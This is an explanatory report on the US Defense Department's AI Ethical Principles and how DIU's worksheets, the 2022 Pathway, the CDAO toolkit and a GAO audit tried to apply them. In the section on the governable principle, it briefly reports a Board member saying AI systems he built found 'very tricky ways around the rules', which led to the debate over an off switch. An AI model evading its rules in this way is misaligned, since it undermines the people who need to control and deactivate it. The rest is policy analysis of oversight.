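# The Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines and the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles

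## Where did the Pentagon's five AI principles come from, and what do they say?

The AI Ethical Principles are five short statements on how the US military should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted them on 24 February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technologists and business leaders, had proposed somewhat different wording four months earlier. Under the principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to both personnel software and weapons. DoD later built on them in worksheets for AI projects (2021), a department-wide plan (2022) and a revised directive on autonomous weapons (2023).

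### The bodies and the force of their documents

The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, is easy to confuse with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies. DoD set up the Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from business, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it while it worked on AI. Defense Secretary Ash Carter launched DIU in August 2015 under the name DIUx, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Our Mission*. The Board no longer exists under its old name because DoD merged it in early 2026 with the much older Defense Science Board, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

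The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD created in June 2018 to coordinate its AI work, was responsible for putting the principles into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) succeeded it in 2022. CDAO and DIU now both report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, as Michael (2026), who holds that post, told the House Armed Services Committee.

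The Defense Innovation Board could only recommend the five principles. *AI Principles*, its October 2019 report proposing them, states that the Board "does not speak for DoD". CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* noted at the time that the department was free to accept, modify or reject the advice. Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020). Unlike the Board's recommendations, a memorandum from the Secretary carries authority over everyone in DoD. But what it requires depends on its wording, and the five principles name no deadline, approving official or consequence for a breach.

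An office's guidelines, such as DIU's worksheets, govern that office's own projects. A strategy, such as DoD's 2022 plan, sets goals and assigns tasks. A directive is standing, binding policy. DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires AI in the weapons it covers to be "consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles". The directive therefore gives the principles more force for those weapons than the 2020 memorandum did, though none of these documents is a statute.

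### Project Maven and the request of 2018

The request to the Board followed a protest by Google employees over Project Maven, under which the company was helping DoD apply AI to the video and images that guide airstrikes. In May 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*. Google then declined to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

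On 11 July 2018, Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at DIUx, told a public meeting of the Board that DoD wanted its help with AI principles. C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) linked the request to the discontent at Google. Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) did too, adding that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had asked for the study and that DoD's leaders feared more resistance from the companies whose talent they needed. The Board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, gave a slightly different account in Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), saying the demand came from DoD's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, with Mattis's enthusiastic support.

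Project Maven was probably only one reason for the principles. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had already committed DoD to leading in military ethics, and in the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress had told the department to develop ethical policies for AI. Existing policy was also incomplete, because the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 covered autonomy in weapons but not AI that sorts intelligence or predicts engine failures.

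Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, JAIC's director, thought Google might have stayed with Maven if DoD had had the principles when the project began. "Maybe we would have had a different outcome", he told reporters in 2020, according to an AFP story archived by CIMPLE (2020). This is hard to believe fully, because in their letter, which CSET quotes, Google employees objected to giving any help with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes", and the principles permit both.

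### What the Board did and proposed

The Board planned to publish the principles in June 2019 but took until October. It held two public listening sessions, the first at Harvard, and three roundtables with experts, and it collected almost 200 pages of public comments. It also ran a classified "red team" session to look for weak points in the principles and a tabletop exercise to test them in realistic scenarios. More than 100 experts contributed. Board member Michael McQuade said some participants believed that AI has no ethical use. The members started from 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

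The Defense Innovation Board approved five AI principles on 31 October 2019 at Georgetown University. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a unanimous vote after a discussion that centered on whether AI systems need an off switch.

The report treats the principles as an addition to rules that already bind the military, above all the law of war. Its twelve supporting recommendations give more detail than the principles on how to put them into practice. The Board asked the Deputy Secretary to create a steering committee that would check AI projects against the principles. It asked JAIC to assess whether DoD was applying the principles properly, and to sort DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk so that mature, low-risk tools could go ahead quickly while riskier ones got more scrutiny. Other recommendations covered better testing methods, benchmarks that compare AI with human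 performance, training for staff from junior ranks upward, and research on making AI results reproducible.

### From the Board's wording to the department's

The table compares the main phrases of the Board's proposal with those of *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense's release of 24 February 2020.

| Principle | The Board's proposal, October 2019 | DoD's adopted text, February 2020 |
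|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias", in combat or non-combat systems, "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
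| Traceable | An engineering discipline advanced enough that "technical experts" have an "appropriate understanding" of the systems, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Development and deployment such that "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" of the systems, with the same auditable elements |
| Reliable | An "explicit, well-defined domain of use"; lifelong testing of "safety, security, and robustness" within it | "Explicit, well-defined uses"; lifelong testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" within them |
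| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences"; "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department and that the "spirit and intent" had survived, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). This seems fair for much of the text. DoD changed the Board's advisory "should" to "will", which makes the adopted version firmer in one respect.

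The omission of the word "outcomes" is harder to dismiss. In *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had identified that word as the most important part of the responsible principle. Suppose an AI system gives a bad recommendation, everyone involved handles it with proper care, and the wrong people die in a lawful attack. Somebody would still have to answer for that result under the Board's wording, while under DoD's it may be enough to show that the judgment and care were appropriate.

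The edit leaves the law unchanged. The supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes three layers of responsibility: the first falls on those who design, buy and test a system, the second on commanders who use it in combat, and the third applies afterwards, through military justice and the liability of the United States as a state. All three remain, but DoD gave up a policy duty that went beyond them.

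DoD also replaced "human beings" with its own "personnel", which on a natural reading leaves out a contractor's engineers. The Board had warned that the government protects some contractors against claims for harm to third parties, and that this may encourage them to take more risk.

In naming the second principle, the Board avoided "fairness", the term AI researchers mostly use, because DoD holds that fights should not be fair. It wants an advantage large enough that adversaries do not start one. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* reported that McQuade told the meeting, "In many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair". The Board also thought some bias was desirable, such as a targeting system's bias toward combatants and away from civilians, so both versions of the principle cover only "unintended" bias.

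The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat, where DoD does not mean to hurt anyone. It gave promotion as an example, since a model that learns from past promotion records may repeat the prejudices in them and so harm service members.

The change from "avoid" to "minimize" is real but modest. "Minimize" accepts that some bias will remain, but the Board had only asked for "deliberate steps" to avoid it, so both texts require effort without guaranteeing a result. Without the phrase "harm to persons", the duty covers unintended bias of every kind, including bias that only wastes money. However, the text no longer gives a program office with little time a reason to look first at bias that injures people.

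DoD arguably improved the traceability principle by changing "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which Shanahan pointed out includes more people. The Board had itself written that commanders, operators and legal advisers all need to understand the systems under their authority, which supports the broader wording. To make systems traceable, the Board had in mind datasheets that record where training data came from, logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and automatic probes that feed a system hypothetical cases to check for bias or brittleness. However, DoD did not define "relevant", which weakens the new phrase.

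The edits to the reliable principle drew little comment at the time, though they may matter to testers. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy tries to fool it, while effectiveness means that it does its job. A system can be effective on a test range and fail in bad weather, and "domain of use" suggests such conditions more clearly than "uses". Testing for safety and security would catch some of these failures, but the Board doubted that testing could catch them all. The Board wrote that existing methods are insufficient for systems that keep learning, and that covering every interaction among layered AI systems "may in fact be impossible".

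The governable principle has the most complicated history. The draft before the Board in October 2019 called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems, without mentioning people. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the Board, objected. He said AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules", and he wanted an explicit off switch for a human to press. Milo Medin of Google described a more automatic safeguard, a separate processor that monitors the software and blocks prohibited actions. The members settled on "human or automated" disengagement. DoD then removed those words, leaving the text close to the draft Hillis had objected to.

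This change lost less than it first appears, because an automatic cut-off alone would have satisfied the Board's wording. The Board deliberately avoided a stricter rule for AI, explaining in a footnote that DoD already owns weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point and that such a rule "could constrain the Department". Still, the adopted text does not say who or what must be able to shut a system down. Draft legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would settle this by requiring that human operators keep "a means for human intervention".

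DoD also cut the word "escalatory". The Board had worried that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could stop the escalation, and it cited the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market. The phrase "unintended behavior" still covers such escalation but no longer mentions it explicitly.

### Early assessments

Outside analysts mostly welcomed the principles. CNAS called the Board's list a milestone but said the real challenge of adopting and implementing it was only beginning. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the recommendations were not binding but said DoD would probably carry out many of them. It described the proposal to sort AI uses by risk as among the Board's most consequential.

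Esper's memorandum addressed the complaint that the principles were only advice. It did little about the complaint that they were hard to apply, and most of that difficulty comes from the word "appropriate". Brookings observed that the Board had not tried to clarify the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it took from the 2012 directive. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the word is open to many interpretations, and she worried that the exercise was partly "ethics-washing".

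The Board and the department replied similarly. The Board quoted a statement the US made at international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, that no single level of human judgment suits every system. The right level depends on factors such as what the weapon does and how close civilians are. Shanahan said that DoD had deliberately kept the principles broad so that soldiers would not be stuck with restrictions that advances in technology had made obsolete. These are good reasons not to write one fixed rule, but they do not explain why the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate for a given system. To that extent, Suchman's objection seems to stand.

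Another concern was that the work of putting the principles into practice had barely begun, while DoD was asking Congress for $800 million for JAIC and Maven. Klare (2020) wrote in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* that the five principles could greatly reduce the risks of military AI if DoD carried them out in full, but everyone involved would have to learn them and contractors would have to follow them. DoD officials acknowledged to reporters on the day of adoption that much remained to be done, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), and Shanahan promised procurement guidance, safeguards and training. He said that devising the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was "understanding where those ethics principles need to be applied".

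## How do DIU's guidelines turn the principles into questions for a project?

The DIU Guidelines are worksheets with questions for a project team to answer while it plans, develops and deploys an AI system. DIU published them on 15 November 2021, with a white paper on how its projects had used them. They apply to far fewer people than the AI Ethical Principles but are much more specific about what those people have to do.

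### Why DIU needed a procedure

For each project, DIU posts a problem statement of about two pages, tries to sign a contract within 90 days and then usually runs a prototype project for one to two years. If the product meets the success criteria of the military office that wanted it, DoD can buy it at scale. Jared Dunnmon, then technical director of DIU's AI portfolio, said in the Brookings Institution webinar *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022) that when DoD adopted the five principles, DIU's commercial partners immediately asked what they would have to do.

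The Pentagon's principles "do not prescribe a methodology or offer concrete directions", Dunnmon and Carol Smith wrote in a statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*. Smith works at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. An engineer instructed to "minimize unintended bias", for example, would still have to work out which groups to compare and how small a difference is acceptable.

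DIU began the work in March 2020, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. Dunnmon led it, and his DIU colleague Bryce Goodman coauthored the white paper. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute helped with the drafting, and Smith's *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) lists the report, worksheets and workshops among the institute's own efforts. DIU also took advice from JAIC, companies and academics, according to Vergun's article for DoD's news service, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

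The team tried its methods on prototypes in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis, according to the DIU web page that Currier (2021) reproduced in *Defense Innovation Unit; Responsible AI Guidelines*. This seems a sensible way to write such a document, but it meant that most of the people who first judged the guidelines workable had written them or held DIU contracts.

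### The planning worksheet

Planning comes before anyone builds the system. Dunnmon listed five questions for this phase at the Brookings Institution event:

1. Has the team clearly defined the task, a quantitative measure of performance and a benchmark to compare it with?
2. Has it checked who owns the data, who has access to them, where they came from and whether they are relevant?
3. Has it identified the end users, the other stakeholders and the responsible mission owners?
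4. Has it modeled possible harms, including how likely and how serious they are?
5. Does it have a process for finding and correcting errors and for rolling the system back?

The benchmark is usually the way people do the task today. Dunnmon's reason for asking about it was that a mediocre AI system can be valuable if the current method is terrible, but one that replaces a good method has to be very good. The answer can also end a project. Some partners looked at what it takes to maintain an AI system and doubted that it was worth the cost. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that this "may be the right answer". He did not say how many partners reacted this way, but their doubts are some of the better evidence that the questions are more than a formality.

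The principles make "DoD personnel" responsible without saying which personnel. The worksheet fills part of this gap by requiring the team to identify a responsible mission owner, but it does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate".

The harms question covers who might use the technology, whom it might hurt and how, and how to prevent that harm, both before the system exists and after it goes into use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*. DoD had dropped the Board's phrase "harm to persons" from the equitable principle, and DIU in effect restored the idea for its own projects. Heather Roff, who wrote most of the Board's principles, welcomed DIU's work at the Brookings event but advised teams to take any such harm assessment with "a grain of salt". AI systems can fail in ways that are very hard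 to predict, and the accuracy of a risk estimate depends on its assumptions.

Rolling back normally means returning to an earlier version when a new one doesn't work as intended. The governable principle requires something close but different, the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, part of DoD's later Responsible AI toolkit, has separate questions on who decides to roll back and who decides to deactivate.

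### The development and deployment worksheets

According to MeriTalk's summary of the guidelines, engineers write the code and evaluate it in repeated rounds during development. Dunnmon described four concerns for this phase. The team has to plan how to prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of the data. It has to define how it will measure and report performance, including after deployment. It must also designate who has the power to make and certify changes to the system, and prepare for third-party audits.

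During deployment, people use the system on the real problem, and the team keeps asking the same questions for as long as the system is in use. Is the task still the one the team defined? Do the data still match the conditions in which the system works? Does the system still function, and what harm is it doing? Dunnmon called this the most important part, because testers usually cannot cover every situation an AI system might encounter.

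He also explained why written answers matter once something goes wrong. Suppose a team knows that a system will fail 10 percent of the time and accepts that rate for a certain operation. When the system fails, the team can check whether it had foreseen that kind of failure, which would be hard to determine without a record. If it had, the team may adjust its risk estimate or carry on, since the alternative may be worse. If it had not, the team needs to rethink the system.

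### Who answers, and what happens if an answer is missing

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) says that the company, the DoD partner and DIU's program manager must all address the questions at each stage. The company's engineering team usually had to supply the documentation. DIU provided a technical expert for each project and support from a team that included ethics specialists.

*Ethics for an Automated Army*, a summary from November 2021, describes the questions as a flowchart that prompts contractors to satisfy the principles before they move on to the next stage. A missing answer should therefore hold up a project. But DIU describes the worksheets as program guidelines, not backed by statute. A company may have a contractual duty to comply, and DIU's acceptance of a completed worksheet is the usual evidence that it has done so.

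The standard for completeness is also fairly low. DIU wrote in its review that a team succeeds if it has brought the issues to light and documented them, even if it has not resolved them. On this reading, a project can proceed with an unsolved problem if the team describes it honestly, though a blank answer can stop the project.

### How the questions match the principles

Most of the questions serve more than one principle. The table places each with the principle whose wording it fits best.

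| Principle | Closest questions in the worksheets |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Who are the mission owners, users and stakeholders? (planning) Who may make and certify changes? (development) |
| Equitable | Are the data relevant? Whom could the system harm, how badly and how probably? (planning) What harm is it doing now? (deployment) |
| Traceable | Who owns the data, and where did they come from? (planning) Could a third party audit the system? (development) |
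| Reliable | What are the task, measure and benchmark? (planning) How will the team prevent manipulation of the data? (development) Do the task, data and functions still hold up? (deployment) |
| Governable | How will the team find errors, correct them and roll back? (planning) How will it monitor the system after release? (development) |

The equitable principle is entirely about bias, but none of the main questions Dunnmon listed contains the word. Teams address bias through the questions about data and harms. DIU did look into it in practice, since its 2022 review mentions a company that hesitated to explain how it was checking for unintended bias.

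### An example: finding hidden networks of influence

One project in the white paper used AI to find connections between people and companies in public and commercially available documents. Dunnmon said its purpose was to track criminal organizations. The company Quantifind described its case study in the same white paper as helping analysts counter "foreign malign influence" (*The Report Provides a Process for Operationalizing the DoD's Ethical Principles*, 2021). The two accounts appear to describe the same project.

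The software reads millions of documents and picks out names. It works out whether the John Smith in one document is the John Smith in another, and then looks for relations, such as Bob's investment in Jane's company. The result is a knowledge graph, in which people and organizations are points and their relations are lines.

In planning, the team had to define success at more than one level. The task that matters to DoD is for analysts to spot relations that suggest criminal behavior. Dunnmon proposed testing this with a set of known cases, counting how many the analysts find with the system and how quickly. But the system probably relies on hundreds of separate models for that task, each of which can fail. The team also had to ask whether its data sources were as accurate as it believed. The stakeholders include the analysts who use the system and anyone a resulting investigation could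 affect. If the software merges the records of two people named John Smith, the wrong one may come under suspicion.

Quantifind recounted in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* that, during development, the team had to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases and irregularities they can introduce. The team also learned to keep measuring both each model and the whole system. A model that scores well on its own may still pass on errors that make the final graph wrong.

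The team uses the same measurements during deployment. Dunnmon said the project needed continuous monitoring because it was hard to work out how a failure in one model would affect the analyst's task. The team also has to keep checking its sources, because one that was accurate at the start may not stay accurate. In October 2022, DIU announced in *DIU successfully transitions prototypes to counter foreign malign influence* that prototypes from its work on malign influence had moved beyond the prototype stage.

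The worksheets' contribution to this is unclear. Quantifind's cofounder John Stockton told DoD's news service that they showed promise for speeding up adoption by helping teams find "potentially show-stopping issues" early. But Quantifind wrote that the guidelines mirrored many practices it already followed, and it had an obvious interest in praising a customer.

The white paper's medical case gives clearer evidence that the questions changed what a project team did. In the Predictive Health project, DIU worked with the Defense Health Agency, JAIC and three companies to train computers to recognize cancers and other conditions from archived medical data, according to MilitarySpot (2020). *Ethics for an Automated Army* recounted that, while working through the guidelines, a team realized its system for reading X-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, so it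 tested the model on rare classes of images. A high average score could have hidden that problem, since rare conditions barely affect an average.

### What DIU learned in 2022

Eleven companies with active DIU prototypes piloted the guidelines in 2022. DIU's review of that year is unusually candid for a government office reviewing its own program, and most of its observations are about what went badly.

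Many of the difficulties arose because companies' answers were sometimes too brief for DIU to judge whether the project complied. DIU recommended telling companies in advance how much detail it wanted. It estimated that each of the three worksheets would take roughly two to six hours, but warned that the time would vary a lot with the project's risk. Even so, DIU found the demand on staff "considerable", presumably because experts also have to review and discuss the answers. An office without DIU's specialists would find the work harder.

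Companies also worried about secrecy and the law. The company that hesitated over its bias checks feared exposing commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. It was satisfied once DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted a description of the measurements, not the source code. Others were unsure whether the guidelines were law and brought in their lawyers. DIU concluded that companies should be able to report weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual consequences. This would probably make companies more honest, but it also weakens their incentive to fix the weaknesses they report.

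DIU observed that companies with a solid grasp of Responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. It suggested asking bidders for a Responsible AI plan and giving those with good plans an advantage. However, the sample is small, and the review includes no figures for this correlation. Capable engineers may simply be good at both. If DIU rewarded good plans, companies would learn to write them, which would make the plans less informative.

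The most serious problems came after deployment, the phase Dunnmon had called the most important. In many cases DoD had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a system and depended on the company to monitor itself. DoD customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and most companies that reached this stage were slow or reluctant to share their plans for running and updating their models. DIU added that DoD personnel needed training in how to audit AI systems, and that to its knowledge nobody in the department had yet audited a deployed one. So for many projects, DoD had no independent way to carry out the repeated checks that the guidelines called for.

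DIU also had no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most scrutiny. In 2019 the Board had recommended sorting DoD's uses of AI by risk, and more than three years later DIU was still asking for a simple tool to do it. It also asked DoD to say which of several competing technical standards companies should follow.

DIU updated the worksheets and ran workshops, with a practice case about pizza-delivery drones. It was also working with the Navy to buy tools that monitor models and help explain their outputs. Most of the remaining recommendations needed action from the rest of DoD, often from CDAO.

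### Criticism and limits

DIU's guidance was the first detailed guidance on AI ethics from DoD, but it applied only to DIU's contractors, according to FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance*. Dunnmon said DIU offered the guidelines "not as DoD policy". Goodman hoped for a wider readership, and he and his colleagues had given the white paper to other parts of the government, including the Department of Transportation, the weather and oceans agency NOAA, and groups working on ethics at the Internal Revenue Service and the Justice Department, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021).

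The narrow scope matters most when a prototype succeeds and another part of DoD buys it. Roff worried that an organization set up for speed may "deploy, deploy, deploy" without asking whether training and trust can grow as fast as purchases. A commander who receives the system will tend to assume that it was properly checked and that its users understand its risks. DIU's worksheets may support that assumption for a prototype, but they cannot guarantee that it holds for a larger force working in different conditions.

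A DIU spokesperson told VentureBeat that the guidelines, unlike most ethics guidelines, were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action". "Rooted in action" is fair, but "highly prescriptive" is hard to reconcile with DIU's own review a year later, which advised telling companies that the process is "focused less on compliance" than on raising issues for discussion. The guidelines prescribe detailed questions but mostly leave the people discussing them to decide what counts as a good answer. Those people also want the project to succeed, and much of their information comes from the company selling the product.

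VentureBeat also raised a technical objection. Studies show that methods for reducing bias, including those in the white paper, do not guarantee fair predictions, and bias can enter through how a team frames its problem as well as through its data. DIU's first planning question makes the team state that framing openly, but a clearly defined task can still be unfair. Goodman partly agreed with the objection, saying the guidelines were no cure-all and offered no universally reliable way to fix biased data or badly chosen algorithms.

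The sharpest criticism was about weapons. According to VentureBeat, *MIT Technology Review* pointed out that DIU had said nothing about the use of autonomous weapons. *Ethics for an Automated Army* also found no mention of fully autonomous ones. DIU named four project areas, none of them weapons, although underwater autonomy could have many military uses. DIU may have left out autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 already covered them.

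This is still a limit, because the harms question works differently for a weapon. A team building an X-ray reader can treat any injury to a patient as a failure, but a team building a weapon has to separate the harm it intends from the harm it must prevent. A general question about likelihood and magnitude does not make that distinction. Goodman conceded that the guidelines might not apply to some proposed national security systems because those systems have no route to responsible deployment. That is reasonable, but someone has to be willing to say that a particular system has no such route, and DIU's definition of success does not require anyone to.

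### Are the guidelines still in use?

It is unclear whether DIU still requires the worksheets in 2026. DIU said at the end of its 2022 review that it meant to continue and expand the work. In August 2024 the guidelines and worksheets were among the materials built into the department's Responsible AI toolkit, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar from a DoD information center. Their inclusion doesn't show that DIU's own teams were still filling in the worksheets.

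DIU still works on some of the same problems. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that in March 2026 DIU was looking for a system to test new AI models against benchmarks for particular missions. It also wanted to measure whether people and AI together achieve better results than either alone, much as Dunnmon had proposed judging the knowledge graph by what analysts could find with it. Such tests could supply better evidence for the questions on performance, but they would not show who the mission owner is or whom a system might harm.

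## What did the 2022 plan ask of the whole department, and how much has been done?

DIU could attach its worksheets to its own contracts, but the five principles cover every AI system DoD builds or buys. In June 2022, DoD tried to apply them everywhere through its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which assigns 64 tasks to offices across the department. Twenty-nine of those tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also redefined "Responsible AI."

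### The memorandum of May 2021

The Pathway began with an order that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on 26 May 2021. Her memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), reaffirmed the five principles and dated their adoption to 21 February 2020, three days before DoD announced it.

Hicks added six "foundational tenets", which describe what DoD has to set up to get AI that meets the principles.

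| Tenet | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability, both across DoD and within each component (a military service, agency or command) |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools, policies and guidance for managing risk throughout the acquisition of an AI product |
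| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the formal requirements for AI systems |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with companies, universities, other agencies and allies, and work on global norms |
| Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI |

The requirements tenet is potentially the strongest of these. A program office can agree with the traceable principle and do nothing about it, but if a system's formal requirements include a log of every user, the contractor has to build the log and testers have to check that it works.

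Hicks gave most of the work to a new Responsible AI Working Council. The military departments, the Joint Staff and 14 other offices had two weeks to name representatives, who had to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equivalent rank. DIU was not on the list, although JAIC could approve extra members. The council was weaker than the steering committee the Board had proposed in 2019, because the council's main job was to write plans and recommendations, and officers of that rank can coordinate the services but have little power to overrule them.

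The council was supposed to finish the Pathway within 150 days, by late October 2021. DoD issued it about eight months later.

### What the Pathway assigned

The Pathway groups its 64 tasks, which it calls lines of effort, under the six tenets and assigns each task to particular DoD organizations. CDAO has the central role of issuing guidance and policy, and the components carry out most of the work. The components also have to identify the people and resources for that work themselves, so their progress depends partly on what they are willing to commit.

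Some lines of effort are easier to check than others. One of the first that DoD completed required components to designate or hire "Responsible AI leads" to support the rest of the work, which an auditor can verify with a list of names. Others aimed to develop the "tools, processes, and resources" for building the principles into each stage of an AI system's life. An office could reasonably call such a task complete once it had published a guide, even if few people used it.

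The Pathway argues that Responsible AI will speed up the adoption of AI, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. This is plausible, but it also makes it easy to judge Responsible AI by the speed of adoption, which has little to do with ethics. An official who decides that the process slows adoption can reject it on the Pathway's own terms.

Hicks had instructed the council to build on "existing efforts, processes, policies, and structures". DIU's worksheets, published while DoD was still working on the Pathway, were the department's most developed procedure. Their clearest influence on the rest of DoD came through CDAO's toolkit, a year and a half after the Pathway.

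### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit is a voluntary online collection of assessments, technical tools and document templates. It incorporates DIU's guidelines and worksheets, and it includes a guide to risk, which DIU had asked for in its 2022 review.

The central assessment is called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps. A team first sets foundations by identifying the laws, policies and principles that apply to its project and writing down its concerns. It then turns those concerns into things it can measure or test, uses tools from the collection to reduce the problems it has found, and evaluates whether the project now meets its goals. The last two steps are to log the decisions and evidence so that others can trace them, and to monitor the system once people are using it.

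With the X-ray reader from DIU's medical project, for example, the concern would be that the system might fail patients with rare conditions. A team using the toolkit would measure the error rate on images of those conditions, then log the result and who accepted it. A team using DIU's worksheets would do much the same, but the toolkit gives more help in turning a concern into a test.

CDAO also intended the results to be used as evidence in the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. That would give programs that need approval a reason to keep good records, even though the toolkit is voluntary.

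### CDAO loses its direct line to the top

CDAO, the office in charge of the Pathway, replaced JAIC, which began under DoD's chief information officer. Hicks made the change and had CDAO report directly to her, which she later said was meant to produce an "empowered" organization. But in June 2024, two documents meant to define CDAO's role were still drafts, and the DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the rest of the department did not clearly know what the office was responsible for. DoD has since issued a directive that serves as CDAO's charter.

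On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to bring strategy, research and deployment together so that AI would reach users faster. Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, thought the rest of the military would take the move to mean that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intent.

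CDAO's acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, disagreed. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the move had let the office concentrate on "execution of capability". Shanahan's prediction about AI as a whole looks wrong so far, given how much attention Hegseth has paid to AI. But an office can get better at delivering AI while its Responsible AI work shrinks, and the staffing figures below suggest that this is roughly what happened.

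DIU once reported to the same under secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service, and senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence". Congress responded in the defense authorization act for 2024 by requiring DIU's director to report directly to the Secretary.

### What GAO found

The best evidence on how far DoD has carried out the Pathway comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO began its review in September 2024 at the request of a Senate committee and published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026.

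GAO asked about one AI use case at each of ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks with some independence. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which is also the source for most of the results below.

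| What GAO examined | Result for the ten components or their cases |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |
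| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four respondents said there were none |

DoD had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent them all. The survey closed on the day Feinberg moved CDAO, so its results predate both the reorganization and Hegseth's new strategy.

The four cases with no matching requirements are the most worrying result, because a tenet would start to bind a contractor through formal requirements. They do not prove that the systems are unsafe, since a program may require thorough testing without anyone having connected the requirement to Responsible AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the tenets were four years old by then, and these officials could not point to any effect on what their programs had to deliver.

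NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) drew attention to the six teams that had identified risks. The four teams that had identified none are arguably more concerning, unless their projects were too new, because every AI system used in military operations has risks and DoD wants its teams to find them.

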